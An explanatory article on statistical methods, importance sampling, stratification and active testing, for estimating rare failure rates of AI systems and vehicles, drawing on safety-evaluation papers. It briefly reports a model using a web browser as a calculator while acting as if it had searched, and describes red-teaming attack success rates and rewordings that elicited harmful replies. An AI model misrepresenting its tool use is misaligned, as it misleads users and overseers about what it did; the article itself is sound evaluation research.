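# Estimating AI failure rates from deliberately skewed tests: importance sampling and active testing

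## Why random testing cannot measure a rare failure rate

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating how often an event happens under one set of conditions from trials run under another. The tester deliberately over-samples the conditions in which the event is likely, then weights each trial to undo the over-sampling. Physicists developed the method to calculate how many particles get through a radiation shield. Engineers now use it to estimate how often automated cars would crash, and AI researchers use it to estimate how often a language model produces a particular rare output. Active testing applies the same idea to a fixed collection of inputs. The tester randomly selects which inputs to label, giving some a higher chance of selection than others, and corrects the estimate for those unequal chances. People use both methods because testing at random and counting the failures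 takes too many tests to be practical when failures are rare.

To define a failure rate, a tester needs a system, such as a language model or the software that drives a car, a target distribution of inputs, usually that of normal use, and a rule that sorts every result into failure or no failure. The tester wants to estimate the failure rate, mu, which is the probability that an input drawn from the target distribution ends in a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) states the task in this form and calls it low-probability estimation when mu is too small for a random sample of practical size to reveal.

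Small values of mu matter because some systems handle so many requests. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests and handles ten million a day fails about 100 times a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers more than a billion users running AI agents at once, where even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur many times.

### The relative error of naive Monte Carlo

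Naive Monte Carlo draws n inputs independently from the target distribution, runs the system on each, and divides the number of failures by n. On average this gives exactly mu, so the method is unbiased, but the spread of its estimates is a problem when failures are rare.

Score each test 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The average score is mu, and since 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0, the average squared score is mu as well. The variance of one score is therefore mu − mu², or mu(1 − mu). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. Dividing that by mu gives the relative error, which is the standard error as a fraction of the thing being measured:

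relative error = √( (1 − mu) / (n × mu) )

When mu is small, 1 − mu is close to 1, so the relative error is approximately 1/√(n × mu). The product n × mu is the expected number of failures, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures occur, however many tests pass. With 100 expected failures, the relative error is 10%, and with 25 it is 20%.

For a failure rate mu of 1 in 100,000, estimating mu with a relative error of 10% requires n = (1 − mu)/(0.01 × mu), or about 10 million tests, nearly all of which pass. Halving the error to 5% takes about 40 million. Relative error here means one standard error divided by mu. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) instead sets the requirement on the half-width of the confidence interval. At 95% confidence, a half-width of 10% takes 1.96² times as many tests as a standard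 error of 10%, or about 38 million.

Relative error matters when failures are rare. An estimate of zero is within 0.00001 of the truth here, but every system with a tiny failure rate would get the same estimate, including one that never fails. This is why *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, calls zero "a lousy estimate" by the relative standard. Wu and Hilton note that once mu falls well below 1/n, the sample average is almost always 0 and cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

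If mu is 1 in 100,000 and the tester runs 10,000 tests, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no failures and estimating zero. There is a 9% chance of seeing exactly one failure, which gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, ten times too high. No possible estimate is close to mu, because the estimate must be a multiple of 1/n, which here is 1 in 10,000.

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small language models. They gave each method 65,536 model calls, but to get reference values to check the methods against, they had to draw about 4.3 billion random samples per model and input distribution. Even that sample contains only around four occurrences of an output with probability 10⁻⁹, so by the formula above, the reference value for such an output has a relative error of nearly 50%.

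### What zero failures establish

A run without failures still puts an upper bound on mu. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − mu)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives n × ln(1 − mu) = −2.996, and for small mu this is very nearly mu = 3/n. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester can report 3/n as a 95% upper bound. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. That is thirty times the true rate in the running example, and the tester cannot tell from the run how far below the bound the true rate lies.

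*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to published safety test suites for language models. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score on it gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight suites compared has 2,100 prompts, which gives a bound of 0.14%. The table shows Kaur's figures for the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes every test. It also shows the number of tests needed to estimate that rate with a 10% relative error.

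| True failure rate | Clean run of 520 | Clean run of 2,100 | Clean run of 10,000 | Clean run of 100,000 | Tests for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% | about 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | about 10 million |

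Clean runs are therefore good evidence against common failures but not against rare ones. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests with no failures. That is far fewer than 10 million, but a system whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 would pass them all only one time in twenty. A system has a fair chance of passing only if its failure rate is several times lower than the bound.

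The bound also assumes independent tests, but many test suites contain families of prompts built from one template. Under the standard correction, which Kaur gives, families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1 within each make the variance of the failure share 1.9 times as large, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.

### Finding failures is a different job from measuring them

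Everything so far applies to tests drawn from the target distribution, but testers of AI systems often draw them from elsewhere. They collect hard cases, or they do red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the system, and they report the share of attacks that succeed.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 hard prompts make a model fail. If prompts of that kind make up 1 in 100 of normal uses, they contribute 2 failures per 1,000 uses. If they make up one in a million, they contribute 2 per 10 million. The test failure rate is 20% in both cases, so we can't tell from the test which one applies. Zhao and colleagues criticize worst-case testing of cars for the same reason. They say it exposes a control system's weaknesses but doesn't account for how often the worst case occurs on the road, so it gives too little information about real-world risk.

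Passing a hard test set guarantees that a system will do even better in normal use only if the set covers every way in which the system fails. Kaur gives a counterexample in which all the failures occur on inputs that the tests almost never include but that come up constantly in normal use. A clean result on the tests then places no limit on mu. Kaur also found some empirical support for this concern by comparing AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, using a similarity score based on shared words. Prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and the benchmarks may be much closer to what real attackers type.

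The share of successful attacks also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an older Meta model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from sampling 392 responses per request and scoring the most promising one, while the 31% came from sampling a single response. A request that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so this difference in counting alone could explain much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests, without any attack method, to a smaller Llama 2 model fifty times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. None of these figures is a failure rate in use, unless users send the same requests and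 make the same number of attempts.

A single confirmed failure proves that the system can fail in that way and gives engineers something to repair. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming as an "existence proof" of this sort that doesn't attempt to quantify. One failure doesn't show how common the problem is, because the prompt that triggered it may come up daily or never again, and any number of other prompts may trigger the same failure. Even a failure found in a random sample is weak evidence about the rate. Kaur calculates that one failure in 520 random tests raises the odds that the rate is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 20,000 by a factor of slightly less than two.

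### Skewing the tests and weighting the results

A tester can still estimate a failure rate from hard tests if they know how much more often each test came up than it would have in normal use. *Monte Carlo* (Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann, 1957), a draft chapter written at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, explains this with two dice. The player estimates the probability of throwing a total of three, pretending not to know that it is 1 in 18. By the relative-error formula, getting within 10% takes 1,700 throws of fair dice.

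If both dice are loaded so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6, the probability of a one followed by a two rises from 1/36 to 1/9, and so does the probability of a two followed by a one. A total of three therefore comes up four times too often, and the player counts each as a quarter. In 900 throws there will be about 200 threes, which count as 50, or 1 in 18 throws. The same 10% precision now takes 350 throws. If the dice are loaded further, so that only ones and twos come up, half of all throws are threes, each counted as 1/9, and 100 throws are enough.

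The player can work out the quarter from the loading alone, without knowing the answer. This makes the method useful on real problems. There, the skewed distribution the tester draws from is called the proposal distribution, and the weight on each result is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Kahn warns that a sample skewed towards one quantity estimates others badly. For example, a shielding calculation designed to measure how many particles get through will be very poor at measuring how many bounce back. A tester who skews towards one kind of failure should likewise expect poor estimates of other kinds.

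Importance sampling came out of work on radiation shields. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds its classical formula in a paper that Herman Kahn wrote in June 1949, where he called it "quota sampling". Andral finds the present name, which Kahn credited to the physicist Gerald Goertzel, in print from 1950. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, presented the method as one of three general ideas for getting the same accuracy from fewer samples.

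### Which cost to save, and in which situation

Running a test and labeling its result can take vastly different amounts of effort. In a driving simulator, running a test takes a lot of computation, but labeling it takes no extra work because the program records collisions automatically. Wu and Hilton likewise measure their budget in model calls, because a computer can check instantly whether a model produced a given word. When the failure is bad medical advice, the model may answer a million prompts overnight, while doctors have time to read only a few hundred answers. The judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides whether a result counts as a failure, can also be another model or a simple text match, which is cheaper than a doctor but makes its own mistakes.

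A tester who wants to save labels can run the system on every input and use the outputs to choose which ones to label, but one who wants to save runs has to predict where failures will occur before seeing the outputs.

Most testers are in one of three situations. Some have a fixed pool of unlabelled inputs, such as a log of past requests, where each input normally counts equally and labels are scarce. Others have a simulator with adjustable conditions, such as the speed of a car that cuts in and the gap it leaves. They can generate any number of dangerous cases, but they need a realistic model of how often such conditions occur. Zhao and colleagues fitted theirs to recorded lane changes, because road testing would have taken too many miles. The rest test a language model, where a failure may be rare because few prompts cause it, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments, or because the model's random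 choice of words rarely produces it in answer to a fixed prompt. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, study the second case, directing more of their sampling towards half-finished answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

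## Defining the target distribution and the failure before sampling

Changing the target distribution changes the importance weights, so the same tests give a different failure rate. A tester therefore needs to state the users and period the rate covers, and the unit of counting.

The choice of unit alone can greatly change the failure rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules, counting views rather than posts. If one post in 10,000 breaks a rule but gets 100 times as many views as each of the others, the rate is 1 in 10,000 by posts and about 1 in 100 by views. Testers of a language model must also choose whether to count replies, conversations or users.

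### Where the target distribution comes from

The most direct source for the target distribution is a record of real use. If each of N logged requests counts equally, p(x), the target probability of input x, is 1/N for each request. For Pinterest, p(x) is a post's views divided by all views that day. In both cases the tester knows p(x) exactly and can weight any skewed draw from the record. But the record stands in for future use, and any input missing from it has a probability of zero.

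Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each sampled conversation off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Their rates describe only the traffic left after they excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, traffic from OpenAI's API and coding tool, and users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data.

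After each release, they compared the forecasts with the rates in actual use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Changes in what users asked explain little of this error. Williams and colleagues calculate that if the test setup had matched the real product perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A realistic pool of prompts is not enough if the tools around the model behave differently in the test. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, but the simulation was better for most of the categories that changed substantially.

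People outside the company can't use its logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. With about 100,000 of them, 95% of their estimates fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For six categories related to tool use, which is uncommon in WildChat, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

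A tester can also fit a statistical model to recorded behavior, as Zhao and colleagues did with lane changes. The fitted formula gives p(x) for any conditions, including ones nobody recorded. But dangerous conditions are often the rarest in the data, so the formula is least reliable for them. If it gives a dangerous condition a third of its true probability, the estimated rate of failures from that condition will also be a third of the true rate, however many tests the tester runs.

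A formal distribution, meaning one defined by rule, needs no fitting. Wu and Hilton defined eight such distributions of text, including random hexadecimal characters, random English words, and the phrase "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. They drew each token (a word or piece of a word) independently, so p(x) is the product of the token probabilities. These distributions are ideal for checking an estimation method, but nobody uses a language model this way, so the resulting rates can't be used to predict failure rates in real use.

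A language model can generate more lifelike imitations of user prompts. Its probability for a prompt is the product of the probabilities it gave to each successive token. The tester needs access to those probabilities, which a commercial provider may not disclose. If the generator first makes a hidden plan or rewrites its drafts, this product no longer gives the prompt's total probability, because many different drafts could lead to the same prompt and the tester would have to add up the probabilities of them all. Even with an exact p(x), the tester has to check the imitation against real users.

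If the tester can draw from the target distribution but can't calculate p(x), naive Monte Carlo still works. The tester can also draw a large pool of N inputs once, treat each as having probability 1/N, and skew the choice of which ones to run or label. But a pool of a million inputs will contain only about ten of a kind that occurs once in 100,000, and probably none of a kind that occurs once in ten million. The tester also can't use hard cases from outside the pool, such as attacks written by hand, because their weights are unknown.

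Sometimes the unknown part cancels out of the weight. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for conversations in which a simulated user talks to a deliberately unsafe version of a model. The same simulator writes the user's messages under both the target and the proposal distribution, so their probabilities cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the model's replies in the weight.

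### Random inputs and random outputs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail on one attempt and pass on the next. Write mu(x) for the probability that input x ends in a failure, taken over the system's own random choices. The total failure rate is the average of these over the target distribution:

mu = Σ p(x) × mu(x)

Wu and Hilton remove the randomness in the output by always taking the model's most probable token, so mu(x) is either 0 or 1 and mu is the probability of drawing an input that fails. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and estimate mu(x), and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* does the same.

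A total rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that one input in 100,000 always fails, or that every input fails once in 100,000 attempts. In the first case, engineers could block the bad inputs. In the second, there is nothing to block, and anyone who asks often enough will get a failure. A test with one reply per input can't tell the two apart. If the tester draws m inputs and k replies to each, the variance of the estimate is

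( variance of mu(x) + average of mu(x) × (1 − mu(x)) / k ) / m

Extra replies to the same prompt reduce only the second term. If some prompts always fail and the rest never do, that term is already zero, and repeating prompts wastes money.

Angell and colleagues show how many harmful replies a test can miss when it takes only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. When the model always chose its most probable token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Like the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues found, the 74% doesn't measure how often a model fails in use.

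They also found that mu(x) can change greatly with the wording. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. One request asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated probability of a harmful reply was 9.3 in 10 million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings, about 200,000 times higher. Published examples like this one show the most extreme rewording, and the reference samples of 10,000 replies are too small to confirm a rate near one in a million. The high rates are more reliable, because plain sampling from the worst rewordings quickly produced harmful replies.

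A failure rate for one prompt therefore applies only to that exact wording. If users chose equally among those 26 wordings, Phi-4's average failure rate would be 0.19/26, or about 1 in 140, even if the other 25 never failed. A tester who tried only the original wording would have reported about 1 in a million. To give a rate for a question, the tester needs a distribution over the ways people ask it.

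Angell and colleagues also used the failure rates of individual prompts to forecast the worst case. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request appeared in both parts. This made the test easier than predicting results for new topics.

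### When the judge is wrong

So far we have assumed a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and that the judge catches every failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the results that pass. Ten million random tests would contain about 100 failures and produce about 10,000 false alarms. About 100 of every 101 flags would be false, and the measured failure rate would be about 101 times the true rate.

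If r is the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and f is its false-alarm rate, then

measured rate = r × mu + f × (1 − mu)

and solving for mu gives

mu = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. In the example, the measured rate is 0.00101, and subtracting a false-alarm rate of 0.001 leaves the correct rate of 0.00001.

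In practice the tester has to estimate f, and when failures are rare it is nearly impossible to do so precisely enough. An estimate of 0.00099 instead of 0.001 doubles the corrected failure rate, and an estimate of 0.00101 reduces it to zero. To get the standard error on f down to 0.00001, which is still as large as mu, people would have to check the judge on about 10 million results that pass. A 10% relative error on mu would require a billion.

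The same problem occurs in less extreme cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% (3 mistakes in 94 cases). Whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of a set, the formula gives a negative rate, which the paper replaces with zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when r is close to f. Reusing r and f from one tested model on another assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both.

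For rare failures, it is better to have people check the judge's flags. If they check correctly, this removes the false alarms, and the only remaining error comes from failures the judge missed. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% then makes the estimate 10% too low, which is a small error compared with the one from false alarms. Low sensitivity is more serious. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge catches one failure in five, a run of n tests without a flag gives a 95% upper bound of 15/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. If nobody knows the judge's sensitivity, the run gives no bound.

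Skewed testing can make the judge's mistakes more prominent. Angell and colleagues use the judge's verdicts to choose their proposal distribution. Ideally, it would generate only replies that the judge flags, in proportion to their probability under the target distribution. With the judge in the example above, 100 of every 101 replies from this proposal would be false alarms. The weights correct for how often each reply was sampled but not for wrong labels, so the estimate converges to the rate of flags rather than the rate of failures.

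An imperfect search may do even worse. If a certain phrasing reliably triggers false flags from the judge, tuning the proposal for flags will favor that phrasing. The tuning also ignores failures that the judge misses, so the proposal may rarely produce them, and a person checking the flags won't see them. Using a separate signal to guide the search helps, because the search is then less likely to concentrate on the judge's particular mistakes. Pinterest uses one set of models to score posts for risk and decide which to sample, and a different model to label them.

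The tester also has to measure the judge's error rates under the target distribution. Suppose the judge raises false alarms on 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts but on 1 in 20 risky ones, and half the tests are risky. The false-alarm rate among the tests is about 2.5%, far higher than in normal use, and using it in the correction could easily give a negative failure rate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by sending people a random part of the same skewed sample and weighting the judge's errors the same way as the posts.

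### Reusing the tests when use changes

A tester who has kept the inputs, results and proposal probabilities can estimate the failure rate under a second target distribution without rerunning any tests. Each input's new weight is its probability under the new target divided by its original proposal probability. Pinterest, for example, draws one sample of posts each day and reweights it by the posts' views within each country or part of the site to get a separate rate for each.

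Suppose that 99% of requests to an assistant are ordinary chat and 1% involve tools. A tester runs 5,000 of each and finds 5 failures in chat and 50 with tools. The weights are 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for chat and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for tools, so the estimated failure rate is (5 × 1.98 + 50 × 0.02)/10,000, or 0.109%. If tool use later grows to 30% of requests, the weights become 1.4 and 0.6, and the same 55 failures give an estimated rate of 0.37%.

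If the tester had drawn all 10,000 tests at random from the original traffic, only about 100 would have involved tools, with one failure expected among them. Each tool failure would have a weight of 0.3/0.01 = 30. There is a 37% chance that the sample would contain no tool failures, in which case the new estimate would be around 0.07%, less than a fifth of the true figure. Reweighting works well only if the original proposal tested the newly common inputs often enough.

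It also assumes that requests within each group stay the same. If people start giving the assistant harder jobs to do with its tools, the old tool tests no longer represent current tool requests, and changing the group's weight from 0.02 to 0.6 doesn't fix that. The system has to stay the same too, because the weights adjust for a change in the inputs but not for a model update that changes mu(x). And no weight can make up for inputs that the proposal never produced. Williams and colleagues warn that when a new model gains abilities, old conversations may not contain the requests that would reveal its new failures, and skewing the sample towards risky conversations won't find those failures either.

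## Reweighting skewed tests: the formula, its variance and the best proposal

The weighting that corrected for the loaded dice works for any system. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a proposal distribution q, and let f(x) be 1 if input x fails and 0 if it passes. The importance weight of x is w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the importance-sampling estimate of mu is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × f(x)

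The tester adds up the weights of the failed tests and divides by n, the total number of tests.

In this example, a system receives two kinds of input. Ordinary inputs are 99% of use, and the system fails on one in a million of them. Unusual inputs are the other 1%, and it fails on one in 100 of them. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00010099, or about 1.01 in 10,000. The tester can tell which group an input belongs to, but not whether the system will fail on it. Estimating the failure rate to within a relative error of 10% takes about 990,000 tests with naive Monte Carlo.

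If the tester instead draws half the tests from each group, ordinary inputs have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and unusual ones a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The tester will see about 200 failures in 40,000 tests, almost certainly all on unusual inputs. After weighting, they count as 200 × 0.02 = 4 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 4/40,000, or 1 in 10,000.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

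The average of one weighted result under the proposal is

Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × f(x) = Σ p(x) × f(x) = mu

Here the sums run over all possible inputs. Because q(x) cancels, the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, if and only if q(x) is above zero for every input that can occur in normal use and can fail. This is the support condition. An input with q(x) = 0 is never tested, so its failures are missing from the sum. Since the tester doesn't know which inputs can fail, the safe rule is to keep q(x) above zero wherever p(x) is, as the statistician Art Owen (2018) states in *Importance sampling*.

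Suppose the tester breaks this rule by testing only unusual inputs, each with a weight of 0.01. The estimate converges to 0.0001, which is only 1% too low. But if ordinary inputs failed once in 10,000 times instead of once in a million, the true rate would be 0.000199, and the same tests would still give 0.0001, so the tester could not detect the difference from the results.

The formula also covers systems whose replies to the same input vary at random. If the tester skews only the choice of inputs, the probabilities of the replies cancel and the weight is still p(x)/q(x). For continuous conditions, such as the speed of a car that cuts in, p and q are probability densities and the sums become integrals. Zhao and colleagues use this form.

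### The variance and the ideal proposal

The variance of one weighted result is its average square minus the square of its average. Since f(x) is 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, and the average square is Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x))² × f(x). One q(x) cancels, and averaging n independent tests divides the variance by n:

variance = ( Σ p(x)² × f(x) / q(x) − mu² ) / n

Because the estimator divides by q(x), sampling failing inputs too rarely increases its variance. If the proposal gives a failing input a tenth of the probability it should have, that input adds ten times as much to the sum each time it is drawn.

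All inputs in a group have the same weight, so in the two-group example each group adds (share of use)² × (failure rate) / (share of tests). With half the tests in each group, ordinary inputs add 0.99² × 0.000001/0.5 = 0.00000196 and unusual ones add 0.01² × 0.01/0.5 = 0.00000200. Summing these, subtracting mu² and dividing by n gives a variance of 0.00000395/n. The variance of naive Monte Carlo is 0.000101/n, about 26 times larger. A 10% relative error therefore requires about 38,700 skewed tests, compared with 990,000 tests under naive Monte Carlo.

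Nearly half of the remaining variance comes from failures on ordinary inputs, which the tester will probably never see. The chance of one occurring in 38,700 tests is about 2%. It would add 1.98/38,700 to the estimate, raising it by about half. If none occurs, the relative error estimated from the spread of the results is about 7% instead of the true 10%.

The variance would be zero under the proposal

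q(x) = p(x) × f(x) / mu

The best proposal is p(x | failure), the target distribution restricted to inputs that fail. Every test drawn from it fails and has a weight of exactly mu, the failure rate, so a single test gives the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because drawing from it requires knowing which inputs fail, and calculating the weights requires knowing mu. A usable proposal should imitate it by producing many failures and keeping their relative frequencies the same as in normal use.

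### Why finding more failures can make the estimate worse

Those two aims can conflict, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* splits the variance into a part for each aim. Let r be the share of tests that fail under the proposal, and let p*(x) and q*(x) be the probabilities of input x among failures under the target and the proposal. Then p(x) = mu × p*(x) and q(x) = r × q*(x) for each failing input, and substituting these into the variance formula turns the sum into (mu²/r) × Σ p*(x)²/q*(x).

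The sum Σ p*²/q* is 1 when the two distributions match and larger when they don't. The excess over 1 is called the chi-squared divergence, written χ². The sum in the variance formula is therefore mu² × (1 + χ²)/r, and subtracting mu² gives

variance = (mu²/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

The first term, event scarcity, shrinks as failures become more common in the tests. The second, weight dispersion, is zero if the proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor, and grows if the factor differs between failures. The table gives both terms for the two-group example as the tester moves more tests to unusual inputs.

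| Share of tests on unusual inputs | Failures per 10,000 tests | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Tests for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in normal use) | 1 | 9,901 | 0 | 990,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 998 | 88 | 109,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 199 | 188 | 38,700 |
| 90% | 90 | 110 | 959 | 107,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 9,608 | 971,000 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 99 | 96,096 | 9.6 million |

With 99% of tests on unusual inputs, the tester sees almost 100 times as many failures as with naive Monte Carlo but gains almost no precision. At 99.9%, the estimate needs about ten times as many tests as naive Monte Carlo for the same precision, because the rare failures on ordinary inputs would each have a weight of 990. Choosing the proposal that finds the most failures would therefore mean choosing the least precise one in the table.

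The dispersion of the weights grows quickly when the tester skews many things at once, because each weight is then a product with one factor for each thing skewed. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks, each taking a random length of time. The project takes about 18 days on average, and he wants to estimate how often it takes more than 70. When he made all ten tasks four times as long on average, 10,000 simulations were worth only about five equally weighted ones, and one simulation carried 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that would delay the whole project if they ran late. With 200,000 simulations, he estimated a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, with a variance about 1,200 times smaller than that of naive Monte Carlo.

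### The best split between groups

Each group adds (share of use)² × (failure rate) / (share of tests) to the variance. At the best split, moving a few tests from one group to another can't help, so an extra test must reduce the variance equally in every group. The effect of a small increase in a group's share of tests is proportional to (share of use)² × (failure rate) / (share of tests)². Setting this equal across groups and taking the square root gives the rule:

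share of tests ∝ share of use × √(failure rate)

For ordinary inputs this is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, and for unusual inputs it is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The best split is therefore 49.7% ordinary and 50.3% unusual. Unusual inputs fail 10,000 times as often, but the rule uses only the square root of that ratio, 100, and unusual inputs are also 99 times less common, which almost cancels it.

Even the best split leaves the variance far from zero, because most unusual inputs still pass and the tester can't tell which ones will fail. If the tester learned that all the unusual failures come from a recognizable tenth of the unusual inputs, the best split would cut the variance about 60-fold instead of 26-fold.

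The rule depends on failure rates the tester doesn't know, but a rough guess is often good enough. If ordinary inputs actually failed once in 100,000 times, splitting the tests evenly would still cut the variance about fivefold, compared with about 6.4-fold for the best split.

### Stratified sampling

Instead of choosing each test's group at random, the tester can fix the number of tests in each group in advance and draw at random only within the groups. This is stratified sampling. The estimate is the sum over groups of

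(share of use) × (failures in the group / tests in the group)

This is the simplest safe way to skew tests. The tester needs to know only each group's share of normal use and how to draw fairly from within each group, and doesn't need a formula for the probability of individual inputs. Every group gets tests, so the support condition holds as long as the groups cover all of normal use.

Fixing the number of tests from each group also makes the weights average exactly 1. When the tester picks groups at random, the average weight varies from one sample to the next. This has little effect on a direct estimate of the failure rate, but it causes a large error if the tester estimates the *pass* rate with the same formula and subtracts it from 1. With 38,700 tests split roughly in half, the typical error would be about 50 times mu.

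Stratifying without skewing helps little when failures are rare. Owen (2018) shows in *Variance reduction* that if each group's share of the tests matches its share of normal use, stratification removes only the variance that comes from differences between the groups' failure rates. In the two-group example, that is about 1% of the variance. The rest of the 26-fold gain comes from testing the unusual group more often than it occurs in normal use.

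The best stratified split is called Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It assigns tests to each group in proportion to the group's share of use times the standard deviation of its results, which is √(m × (1 − m)) for a group with failure rate m. For rare failures this is nearly the square-root rule above. If tests cost more in some groups, the tester also divides each group's figure by the square root of its cost per test, as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) note in *TS-Neyman*. If an unusual input cost four times as much to test as an ordinary one, only about a third of the tests should be on unusual inputs.

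A common way to estimate the standard deviations is to run a small pilot and put its results into the formula. This is risky when failures are rare, because the formula assigns no further tests to a group in which the pilot found no failures. A pilot of 100 tests per group would almost certainly find none among the ordinary inputs, and has a 37% chance of finding none among the unusual ones either. Morikawa and colleagues found that after small pilots, rules like this can have a mean squared error more than ten times that of the best possible split.

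Their alternative chooses one test at a time. For each group, it draws a random variance from the range that is plausible given the results so far, then tests the group where one more result would most reduce the variance of the estimate. A group with few tests has a wide range of plausible variances, so it sometimes draws a high value and is tested again. In a trial on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, they grouped the comments by a model's confidence. The method came within about 8% of the best split and had an error 7–14% lower than equal numbers of tests per group, so an equal split is a reasonable choice for a tester with little prior knowledge.

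Neyman allocation's advantage over proportional sampling also varies. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) compares the two on image-recognition tasks, grouping images by how likely the model seemed to be right. Neyman allocation helped a lot on photographs of cars, because the model rarely erred on images it seemed likely to get right, and proportional sampling wasted labels on them. On another dataset, the predictions of correctness barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so the two methods divided the labels similarly. On a third, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the images the model seemed most likely to get right, even though results on those images varied considerably.

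### Defensive mixtures

When the tester can't sort inputs into a few groups, for instance because a model generates them, some inputs may have a very small q(x) without the tester knowing. A defensive mixture protects against this. The tester draws a share a of the tests from the target distribution itself and the rest from the skewed proposal, so the overall proposal is a × p(x) + (1 − a) × q(x). The weight is

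p(x) / ( a × p(x) + (1 − a) × q(x) )

The denominator is at least a × p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/a. If a tenth of the tests come from normal use, the largest possible weight is 10. The variance is at most about 1/a times that of naive Monte Carlo, however bad the skewed proposal is.

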